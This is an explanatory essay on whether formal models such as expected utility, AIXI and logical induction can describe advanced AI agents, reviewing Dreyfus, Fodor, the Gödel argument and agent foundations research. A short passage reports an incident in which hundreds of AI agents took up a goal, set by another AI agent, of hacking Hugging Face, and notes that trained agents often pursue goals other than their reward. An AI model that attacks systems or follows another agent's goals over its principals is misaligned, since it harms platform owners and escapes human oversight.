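# Does the complexity and arbitrariness of minds limit formal models of advanced agents?

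## What is a formal model of an agent, and what is said to limit it?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use the word "agent" for a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal. A formal model of an agent describes such a system in mathematics or code, so that anyone can derive consequences from the description by fixed rules. Economists use these models to study markets, and engineers use them to design controllers. Some AI safety researchers use them to predict how a machine far more capable than people might behave. Critics of this last use hold that thinking is too complicated, too dependent on accidents of history or too unlike deduction for a formal theory to capture. If they are right, theorems about ideal agents may be of little use for understanding the AI systems that companies build.

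The objection is hard to assess in that form because "formal model" can mean at least three things, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

### Mechanisms, compact theories and ideals

A complete mechanistic description lists every part of a system and every rule by which the parts change. For a neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems, this description consists of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the code that runs them. Anyone who has both can compute the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word after any input text. An AI system is therefore already a formal object, however messy thought may be, so the dispute must be about something other than whether a formal description exists.

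Someone can have the description of an agent and still be far from understanding it. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that engineers often cannot follow what their own systems are doing except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. Size is only part of the difficulty, because even a small program can be hard to predict from its outputs. Turing (1950) described a program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

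A compact theory partially predicts a system's behaviour and is much shorter than a full description of the system. The essay *Reducing Agents* discusses a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at anything whose blue reading passes a threshold. "It wants to minimise blue" is a compact theory of this robot, and it predicts the robot's behaviour in most rooms. The theory fails if someone fits the camera with a colour-inverting lens, because the robot starts shooting at yellow things instead of removing the lens or correcting for it.

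The essay's other example is harder to dismiss, because its program does search for the best move in Connect 4. The robot beats a human opponent 37 times in a row. Then someone covers the top of the board for a few seconds, and the robot lets go of its piece without detecting that it never made a move. The essay concludes that any model of an agent that is simpler than the agent's source code will go wrong in some context. This is nearly right (code can contain redundant parts that a shorter theory can safely omit), but every useful abstraction also goes wrong in some context. The value of a shorter theory depends on how often it errs and whether it errs in the cases people care about.

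The best compact theory may also depend on the purpose. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats talk of goals and memory as a kind of compression that researchers choose for its predictive power. His example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can model each tube of the organism as drifting towards a set density while evening out with its neighbours, using equations that include no goals or memory. A developmental biologist attributes goals to the organism's regions and expects it to adapt to disturbances that simple feedback would not handle. According to Hallgren, each description predicts well in some conditions and poorly in others.

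An ideal is an account of how an agent should reason, whether or not any agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations, but this does not settle whether people ought to choose as it prescribes. Economists have also used the same mathematics to describe or predict what people do. One equation can therefore serve as an ideal or as a compact theory of behavior, but using the ideal as a theory requires the extra premise that the agents in question come close to it. Much of the dispute over formal models of advanced AI is about that premise.

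### The expected-utility agent

Suppose an agent values a cup of tea at 1, a cup of coffee at 0.6 and no drink at 0. It can have coffee for certain, or it can accept a coin toss that brings tea on heads and nothing on tails. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome, given the option) × U(outcome)

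The coin toss scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Coffee scores 0.6, so the agent takes the coffee.

The values do more than rank the outcomes. If coffee had been worth 0.4, the agent would still have ranked tea first, coffee second and nothing last, but it would have chosen the toss. A value of 0.6 means that the agent is indifferent between certain coffee and a 60 per cent chance of tea. Doubling all three values, or adding 10 to each, would not change any of its choices. Such values are usually derived from axioms about preference, and the theory does not restrict what an agent may value. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner can maximise expected utility as well as someone who would rather keep it.

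Levine extends the model from a single choice of drink to an agent that acts over time by adding a world-model, which assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe and to what its actions will bring about. The agent uses Bayes's rule to update these probabilities on new evidence, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility over whole futures. Hallgren says AI safety researchers typically have this picture in mind when they discuss the foundations of agency.

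This model requires a great deal of computation. If an agent can take any of ten actions at each of twenty steps, it has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare, even without accounting for chance. Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback. He also describes a model from neuroscience in which the agent keeps only approximate beliefs, drawn from a family simple enough to handle. That model is just as mathematical, so limited computing power is an objection to one formal model of agents rather than to formal modelling in general.

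Critics also challenge expected utility as an ideal. It is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing means to given ends, but *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, lists four standing challenges: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### AIXI, the best-known limiting case

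A limiting case is an agent idealised to have unlimited intelligence or computing power. The one researchers cite most is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) set out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a mathematical definition of AI. In each cycle, AIXI performs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts by considering every computable environment, meaning every environment that some program could simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment's starting weight falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that simulates it. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes's rule as it gains experience, plans over the whole weighted mixture, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves more expected reward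 on average over all computable environments, weighted in this way, though another agent may do better in a particular one. No program can compute AIXI's choices. Hutter's cut-down version, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for up to time *t* per cycle, needs time of the order of *t* × 2ˡ, which for 100-bit programs is more than 10³⁰ times *t*. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that a nearly optimal version is computable in the limit, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to know when they have settled.

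*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) asks how an equation that fits on one line could capture the diversity and complexity of intelligence, and classes AIXI as a theory or definition more than an algorithm. Part of the answer must be that the equation contains no knowledge. AIXI would have to learn everything it knew about chess or chemistry from its observations, and nothing guarantees that what it learned would be short. A one-line definition of an ideal learner is therefore compatible with minds that nobody could summarise.

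AIXI also cannot model itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that do model themselves this way. Genewein and colleagues concede that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and they compare the gap between theory and practice to the one between thermodynamics and a recipe for building an engine. They see a possible connection in that training a large model to predict text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI, though they call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

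### What agent foundations hopes to gain

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of agency, reasoning and goals, mostly to make advanced AI safe. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety work, describes the field's aim as clarifying and formalising the building blocks that plans for aligning a superintelligence might need, such as agency, decision theory and concepts.

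In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argues for studying agents with theorems rather than experiments. Scientists ordinarily observe a phenomenon and look for the laws that explain it. With AI, he says, researchers already know the laws (the learning algorithms and the mathematics of computation) but not which phenomena will follow. For example, they don't know what fraction of systems will converge on the same means, such as gathering resources, whatever their goals. The powerful agents he worries about did not exist when he wrote, and building one to see what it does might be fatal. As a precedent, he cites the theory of computation, much of which Turing worked out before there was a modern computer to test it on.

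Formal models of agents are meant to answer practical questions. *My research agenda in agent foundations* asks how to determine whether a trained system is, or contains, an agent, and whether a powerful optimiser could have an inherently limited domain. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure both in an AI system, because safety depends on both. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a harmless goal will still put the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address.

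In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Levine recounts an example of formal work on this game in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, and neither can be exploited. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, and by Löb's theorem a formal system that can verify this conditional can also prove that both cooperate. Establishing this result did not require building an advanced agent, but whether it applies to any real one depends on how closely real agents resemble programs that search for proofs about each other.

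A commenter on Altair's essay suggests that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly, and that it is premature to assume agency is another. The commenter adds that humans and current AI models are both available for testing, and asks why anyone should trust a theory of agents that explains nothing about either. Altair held that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon he studies, but that position has become harder to maintain. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and notes that the goal came from another AI agent and not from any human.

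### Three sources of difficulty, four claims

People who doubt that minds fit formal theories tend to run three properties together.

Complexity is how much one has to write down to describe something. A language model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a football report, and each task draws on many separate regularities of text. A theory that left out most of these regularities would get the details wrong.

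A mind is arbitrary to the extent that its features depend on accidents of its evolution or training that no general principle determines. *Reducing Agents* borrows the familiar example of humans eating cookies. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but nobody deliberately trying to leave more descendants would eat a cookie unless starving. The taste for sugar was once useful and has persisted. A trait can be arbitrary without being complex, since "likes sugar" is a very short description. The reverse is also possible, since a complete table of perfect play in chess endings is enormous but the rules of chess determine every entry.

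Informal reasoning is any reasoning other than deduction from stated premises, such as judging what is relevant. Turing's example is a driver who stops at red and goes at green, then meets a faulty signal that shows both. Stopping may seem safest, but that decision can lead to a further difficulty that no rule covers. Turing agreed with his opponents that it appears impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality.

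Out of these materials critics have built four claims, which need separate names because they need separate evidence:

- (A) Nobody can restate informal reasoning as explicit rules.
- (B) No compact theory predicts a mind in detail.
- (C) Ideal models misdescribe real advanced agents, even as approximations.
- (D) Nobody can predict the goals of advanced agents in advance.

None of them denies that an AI system has a complete mechanistic description. Nor does any of them follow simply from the one before.

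Turing accepted something close to A but refused to draw the larger conclusion. He separated rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man squeaks when pinched. The absence of rules of conduct does not show that there are no laws of behaviour. For example, a neural network's weights and code determine its response to every input, including the faulty traffic light, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that case.

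The step from B to C is no safer. Calling the Connect 4 robot a maximiser gives the wrong prediction on a blocked board but the right one in 37 ordinary games, so a model can miss details and still be a good approximation in the cases that matter. People also disagree about how much detail a theory of minds could supply, and part of the dispute is over whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness.

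Claim D differs most from the other claims, because the ideal models have no bearing on which goals an agent will have. Expected utility theory takes the utilities as given, and AIXI receives its rewards from outside. An AI system could match either model perfectly and still have goals that nobody foresaw. Reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with an explicit numerical reward, but Levine warns that trained agents often do not adopt that reward as their goal, especially in settings unlike those of their training. He thinks a theory that predicted an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance, and he treats its absence as an open problem. Claim D is the stronger thesis that the problem has no solution.

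## Can informal reasoning be written down as rules?

Claim A is that nobody can restate informal reasoning as explicit rules. Its fullest defence came when machines could do very little informal reasoning. In the 1960s most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols step by step, and many of them expected such programs to handle common sense too. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess its AI work. According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, RAND released his pessimistic report in 1965 over the objections of the researchers he had criticised. Dreyfus kept developing the argument for decades, and other philosophers reached similar conclusions through quite different arguments.

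### Dreyfus and the regress of rules

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, separated two assumptions behind the researchers' optimism. The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to discrete pieces of information. The epistemological assumption is weaker. It holds that formal rules can describe what people do, and that a computer could reproduce the behaviour by following them, even if people follow no rules when they ride a bicycle or recognise a face. Claim A amounts to a denial of the epistemological assumption.

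A cyclist keeps his balance by shifting his weight whenever he starts to fall. A theorist can describe the result with a rule: steer along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The cyclist does not consciously use this rule, and Dreyfus sees no reason to think he uses it unconsciously. The rule describes successful cycling but does not explain how anyone does it.

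Dreyfus attacks the psychological assumption with a trivial task, in which a woman has to pick out the red square from a collection of coloured shapes. Some psychologists of the time held that a complete description of her behaviour would be a set of instructions for producing it, so Dreyfus tries to write the instructions. They would tell her to distinguish a square from a circle by counting the sides, and to find a side by checking whether some points fall on the shortest line between its ends. But people looking at a square do not see points, so the psychologist has to say that she sees the points and counts the sides unconsciously. It is also hard to imagine an instruction for distinguishing red from blue.

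The general argument comes from Wittgenstein, and Dreyfus presents it as a regress:

1. Suppose that all intelligent behaviour follows rules.
2. Applying a rule takes intelligence too, because someone has to recognise that the case at hand is one the rule covers.
3. Applying the rule must then follow a further rule, which someone must also apply, and so on without end.
4. People do manage to act, so at some point they must apply a rule without having a rule for applying it.

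Dreyfus accepted that the regress stops in a computer as well, since a card reader responds to a hole in a punched card without needing a rule about what counts as a hole. But he denied that anyone could break human situations down into units that, like the holes, mean the same thing in every context. In his example, the haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who takes the apple for wax and like moisture to someone who takes it for fresh fruit. "The idea is in the pen" makes sense in a conversation about promising authors, but a program with rules about which objects fit into playpens and fountain pens would have to reject it or guess. A programmer could add a rule for this usage, but speakers could break that rule too and still be understood. Dreyfus admitted that without this further premise about the world, the regress does not prove that computers cannot be intelligent, and that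 his examples might not convince a committed opponent.

Hubert Dreyfus did not convince Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT who had already replied to earlier versions of his argument. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. Dreyfus had argued that no program could work out what words mean in context. Each word's meaning depends on the context, which itself partly depends on what each word means, so a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation is enough to find x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number n is n times the factorial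 of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This looks circular, but a program that follows it stops after n steps.

Papert also described a program by Guzman that found the separate solid objects in a line drawing. Where one edge runs into another to form a T, the junction alone does not show which of the three regions around it is in front. Guzman's program combined many ambiguous junctions into an interpretation of the whole scene, and that interpretation settled what each junction was. Dreyfus objected to programs of this kind. Writing about a similar one that solved picture analogies, he said that each element came with a short list of possible meanings and the program merely chose between them. In a piece of music, by contrast, a syncopated beat exists only as part of the rhythm and is not one of several things that a sound could be on its own.

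Papert was right that mutual dependence is no obstacle to computation, but he had not shown that anyone could write the rules for common sense. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) recounts how researchers from the mid-1970s tried to represent everyday knowledge in data structures and kept failing. Either the facts and rules they wrote took more common sense to understand, or the formulas became so complicated that no child could plausibly have them in mind. Marvin Minsky had predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, but he was soon telling a reporter that it was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Hubert Dreyfus's arguments for impossibility were much weaker than he thought, but his forecast that hand-written rules would fail was a good one.

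### Laws of the brain and rules of thought

Turing's laws of behaviour posed a different problem for Dreyfus, because he accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry. In principle, then, someone could write equations for every process in a person's brain and solve them on a digital computer, which would reproduce the person's behaviour. Dreyfus conceded this but argued that it did not support the epistemological assumption, because the computer would be processing information about chemical concentrations and electrical signals, and its program would contain no rules about apples or pens. He added that if a physical simulation were enough to show that a man is a rule-following machine, it would show the same of boats and planes.

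He also doubted that the simulation was practical, citing Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. This bound would still allow a machine weighing as much as a brain, roughly 1.4 kilograms, to process nearly 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, so it is a problem for exhaustive searches more than for simulating a brain.

The distinction seems right, and it has aged better than the rest of the book. A complete mechanistic description of a thinker need not describe the thoughts in terms the thinker would recognise. Papert made nearly the same point about computers while arguing against Dreyfus. He imagines a sealed machine that sorts blocks into two stacks while observers try to formalise its criterion. They would soon have approximate descriptions, but they might never work out exactly how it decides what is a cube and which cubes go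 on the left. Opening the machine would not settle this, because they would find a long list of instructions for moving data around and nothing like "if six edges are visible, then...". Papert jokes that an observer who did not know what was inside might conclude that programs cannot simulate computers.

Papert took this as a reason not to be impressed when people fail to state their own criteria. It can also support Dreyfus's view. If the way a fairly simple sorting program works cannot be restated in terms of edges and cubes, then a program for common sense might exist without anyone being able to state the rules of common sense.

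Neural networks turned this possibility into a research programme. In 1972 Dreyfus had already noted that a computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that the program would not contain the rules of thumb AI researchers were looking for. By 1988 researchers were training networks with several layers, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought these might show how people behave intelligently without a theory of what they are doing. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may learn typical responses to typical cases, and there may be no theory of everyday physics for her to learn.

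They discuss a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships, which people think about in terms of features such as generation and nationality. A few of the network's internal nodes roughly matched these features, but most had no interpretation of this kind. One can always invent a name for the set of inputs that activates a node and call that a feature. The brothers point out that teaching the network one more association would change what some of the nodes detect, so the invented features are not part of the structure of the subject. (Researchers have since become much better at finding mechanisms inside networks, and how far they have got is a question of its own.)

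Dreyfus and Dreyfus did not expect neural networks to succeed. A network has to generalise from its training examples to new cases of the same type, and they asked what makes two cases the same type. Brey illustrates the problem with someone who has only eaten apples indoors and must decide whether apples are edible outdoors. If the designer restricts the network to sensible generalisations, the intelligence is the designer's, but without that restriction the network may generalise in ways no human would find reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that a network would need human needs and emotions, and something like a human body, to share our sense of what is appropriate. Brey added that it might also need millions of processors, which was not feasible at the time.

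Today's language models have billions of adjustable weights and no body, and they generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject, so the demand for a body was too strong, at least for language. Dreyfus made a similar mistake about speech. In 1972 he judged further progress in speech recognition unlikely, because listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. He was right about listeners, but engineers later built systems that people now use to dictate messages to their phones. These systems learn from large collections of recordings and text which words are likely in which contexts, so nobody had to write down the rules that connect expected meaning to sound.

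### Fodor and the problem of relevance

Jerry Fodor was also pessimistic about general reasoning, although he was one of the main defenders of the theory that thinking is computation and Dreyfus had attacked him at length in *What Computers Can't Do*. Fodor thought the theory worked for processes such as parsing a sentence but failed for the reasoning by which people decide what to believe. *Holism Without Tears* quotes the law he proposed for cognitive science: "the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it."

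His main example was inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Suppose a woman comes home to a wet kitchen floor. A pipe may have burst, the dog may have upset its bowl, or her husband may have mopped. If she remembers that the water company cut off the supply that morning, the burst pipe becomes less likely. Even last night's football result is relevant if her husband cleans the house whenever his team loses. Any belief can be relevant to any other, given the right connecting beliefs, so she cannot list in advance which ones to consult.

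She also prefers simple explanations, and simplicity depends on everything else she believes. "The neighbour came in and fed the dog" is a simple explanation if she already thinks that the neighbour has a key. The same explanation is less simple if she thinks the neighbour moved to Canada in March, because accepting it would force her to revise several other beliefs. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* lists simplicity, relevance, strength and centrality as properties that, on Fodor's view, belong to whole sets of beliefs.

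Fodor combined these observations with a view about computation. He held that a computer transforms symbols according to their form, and that a sentence's form is local, meaning that it doesn't depend on what else the computer has stored. Wilson, in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, a review of Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), locates the main problem in the tension between local processing and global reasoning. A program that processes only the sentence itself cannot determine how much accepting it would simplify the rest of the belief system. But a program that examines the whole belief system before each step will never finish, since even 1,000 beliefs can be combined into about 10³⁰¹ different sets that might jointly bear on a question.

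AI researchers had met a smaller version of this difficulty when they tried to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. If a robot paints a box, the box changes colour and stays where it is. A logical description has to state that painting doesn't change position, because otherwise nothing follows about where the box is afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these statements, since most actions leave most properties alone. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements. Researchers wanted to replace them with a single default, the common sense law of inertia, by which an action is assumed to change nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express such a default, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion.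 Logicians therefore developed systems in which new premises can cancel earlier conclusions, and these deal with most of the technical problem.

Philosophers were interested in a wider problem. In his essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions before acting. The bomb goes off just after this robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore. The law of inertia does not help this robot, because its difficulty is knowing which facts to think about.

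The weakest step in Fodor's argument is the one from "simplicity is a global property" to "local steps cannot detect it". Local steps often compute global properties. A search engine can rank web pages by giving every page a score that depends on the scores of the pages linking to it, then recalculating all the scores until they stop changing. Each calculation uses only the scores of a page's neighbours, but the final ranking depends on the structure of the entire web. This leaves Fodor with only the narrower claim that no program could take account of a whole belief system quickly enough to be useful.

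That claim depends on how well the program has to reason. Dietrich and Fields (1995) traced Fodor's problem to an ideal of rationality built into his account of the mind. People do not always find the best explanation in light of everything they believe, which would take an enormous amount of computation. For example, they sometimes walk to a shop on a Monday even though they know what day it is and that the shop is closed on Mondays. If human reasoning only approximates the ideal, a program needs to approximate it only about as well. Clarke tried to show how a mind made up of many specialised mechanisms could perform abduction, which Fodor had thought would refute that kind of theory.

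Neural networks have since provided a better answer than either reply. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, represents each word or word fragment of its input as a list of numbers. For each fragment, it computes scores that determine how much to draw on each earlier fragment, and training adjusts the weights that produce these scores. A passage of 10,000 fragments has about 50 million pairs, and computer chips can quickly score them all many times over. The network's general knowledge is spread over its weights rather than stored in a list that it has to search, and a large share of the weights (in many designs, all of them) contributes to every word it produces. Applying all this knowledge therefore takes the same amount of computation whether the question is about a kitchen floor or a bomb.

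The transformer does not do what Fodor's ideal reasoner does. No part of it is designed to measure the simplicity of everything the model believes, and it can overlook a fact that matters. But his objection was that a computational system would be paralysed by the attempt to judge relevance, and language models are not paralysed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) puts the frame problem to 13 of them as a prompt in ordinary language, with no worked examples. Researchers in Fodor's day had no system that could have made a sensible attempt. (A written answer about what a robot should ignore is of course easier to produce than a robot that ignores the right things with a bomb in the room.)

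How the networks acquired this ability matters for claim A. Their designers wrote a rule for computing relevance scores from weights, and training set the weights. The designers did not write a rule that connects football results with clean floors. Fodor's argument fails to show that computers cannot do abduction, but nobody has refuted it by writing down how abduction is done.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

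The philosopher John Lucas claimed in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to have proved that no machine can match a human mathematician. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If the argument worked, it would establish something much stronger than claim A, because no program could match the mathematician, whether or not anyone could read its rules.

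The argument concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that contains enough arithmetic, a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, then F could also prove that a proof of G exists, because a proof is finite and can be checked mechanically. But G is equivalent to the statement that no such proof exists, so F would have proved a contradiction. Therefore, if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, F does not prove G, and so G is true.

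Lucas argues from here roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a machine, so that everything she could ever prove is a theorem of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, so F does not prove G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The third step fails. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional as well as the mathematician can. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so F cannot take this step. The mathematician cannot take it either, unless she has some way of knowing that F, the system describing her own mind, is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection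 in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

There is little reason to think she has this knowledge. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction. The system F in the argument would be far more complicated than Frege's, since it would have to generate everything a human could ever prove. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the most Lucas could show was that if I am a machine, I cannot find out which machine I am.

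Penrose replied that occasional slips don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that some mathematical beliefs are beyond serious doubt. He also devised a new version of the argument, in which the mathematician reasons from her certainty that her own methods are sound. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this certainty is the flaw, because a reasoner who knows enough arithmetic and is certain of her own soundness can derive a contradiction from that certainty, whether or not she is a machine. Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously than Lucas or Penrose, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. His theorems do not determine which.

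Mathematicians are nevertheless confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and for good reasons, such as having used them for a long time without finding a contradiction. This confidence rests on informal reasoning about mathematics. Whether anyone could state rules for being reasonably confident of things one has not proved is a more interesting question than the one Lucas asked.

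### A formal theory of educated guesses

Ordinary probability theory does not provide rules for informal reasoning. It requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth, so someone who obeyed it would be certain of everything her axioms imply. A mathematician who is 95 per cent confident of an unproved conjecture violates the theory if her axioms imply the conjecture or contradict it.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this requirement with one a computer can meet. They describe a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.3 expresses a probability of 30 per cent. Each day the market publishes its prices, and a separate program publishes a few more theorems it has proved. Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell at those prices each day. A trader is efficiently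 computable if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A market meets the criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it by making unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all such worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

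Familiar rules of probability follow from this. Suppose the market keeps pricing a statement at 0.3 and its negation at 0.5. Each day, a trader can buy one share of each for 0.8. The pair is worth exactly 1 whichever statement is true, so the trader gains 0.2 a day without risk, forever. This cannot continue in a market that meets the criterion, so in the long run the prices of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

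The same pressure leads the market to give sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has proved. Suppose that each day the market prices the statement that a different decimal digit of π is a 7, and that the digit is too far out for any trader to compute before the market opens. If the price is 0.5, a trader who sells one share a day receives 0.5 each time and pays out 1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of about 0.4 a day. Unless some efficient trader can find a pattern in these digits, the price has to settle near 0.1. A sensible person would give an unknown digit the same probability, even though its value is already determined. Logical inductors also learn to recognise patterns in theorems. If a quick program can list a series of provable statements, the market learns to price each one near 1 by the day the program lists it, even if the proof will not appear until much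 later.

Logical inductors offer a kind of answer to the problem that defeated Lucas. A logical inductor that receives theorems from a consistent set of axioms becomes confident that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from them, and it can stay confident even as that length grows very fast. Its probability for the full statement of consistency, which the axioms neither prove nor refute in standard cases, settles strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor treats consistency as something it can have evidence about without a proof.

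Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders, adding one more each day. It caps the losses of each, gives later traders exponentially smaller stakes, and combines them into a single large trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ on day *n* in any world. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1, the combined trader can never gain more than 1 in total, and so no trader on the list can gain without limit. Such prices always exist as long as traders change their orders smoothly when prices change. (A trader that bought at any price below 0.5 and sold at any price from 0.5 upwards would leave the market with no safe price to set.)

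The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation because it finds its prices by brute force. With only 50 statements and prices to the nearest hundredth, there are 101⁵⁰ combinations of prices, or about 10¹⁰⁰, and the algorithm may have to test a combination against as many as 2⁵⁰ worlds, about 10¹⁵. The number of statements and the required precision both increase from day to day. As with computable versions of AIXI, nobody can tell in general when a price has settled for good.

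Logical induction is still the strongest formal counterexample to claim A, because judging how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true looked like a clear case of reasoning that escapes formal rules. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote down a test for good guessing that fits in a sentence, and a program that passes it. The program tries every efficient trading strategy and lets the successful ones move the prices. One of these strategies may rely on what a good number theorist notices, but nobody has to know which one it is or how it works, so the program doesn't require anyone to write down what a number theorist knows.

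### What learning leaves of the claim

Language models now perform many of the informal skills that these arguments were about. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes success across many domains of AI research and impressive performance on complex tasks. It also describes an intense dispute over whether human-like cognitive capacities or shallow pattern matching explains this success. Claim A does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. If shallow pattern matching is enough to work out what "the idea is in the pen" means, then Dreyfus was wrong to think that a digital computer could not do it.

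Dreyfus had a stronger case about whether people can state the rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing doctors, geologists and other specialists and turning their answers into programs, with what Brey describes as lists of thousands or tens of thousands of facts and rules of thumb. Dreyfus and his brother came to think that such a program could reach the level of a competent advanced student but never that of an expert, because experts stop relying on rules as they improve. A chess master who has seen thousands of positions can see what matters in a new one, and uses the beginner's rules about knights and bishops only as rough guides. If so, the specialists could not have supplied the rules that the engineers wanted.

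A language model is in some respects easier to study than a human expert, because engineers can question it about its methods all day and inspect every one of its weights. But neither approach produces the missing rules. Like the instructions in Papert's sealed machine, the weights determine what the model does but contain no explicit rules about apples, pens or promising authors. A model asked how to recognize a sarcastic remark may give a page of helpful advice. But it did not acquire the skill by following that advice, and a person or a simple program that followed it to the letter would do much worse than the model does. Engineers can therefore build a system that learns a skill and may still be no closer to explicit rules for it.

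Claim A therefore holds only in a weaker form. Nobody has restated most informal reasoning as rules about its subject matter, and the success of machine learning has removed much of the incentive to try. Nobody has proved that it cannot be done, either. Whether standards of good reasoning in general resist codification is a further question, which philosophers have approached through ethics. But a formal theory of intelligent systems does not have to begin with such rules. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the earliest neural networks, argued in 1962 that it is easier to write down axioms for a physical system and work out how it will behave than to write down axioms for the behaviour and design a system to match. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote him with approval. Engineers have followed the first half of his advice, since the procedure that trains a language model is explicit and fairly short,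 but they have had much less success in working out from that procedure what the trained model will do.

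## If rationality cannot be codified, is behaviour unpredictable?

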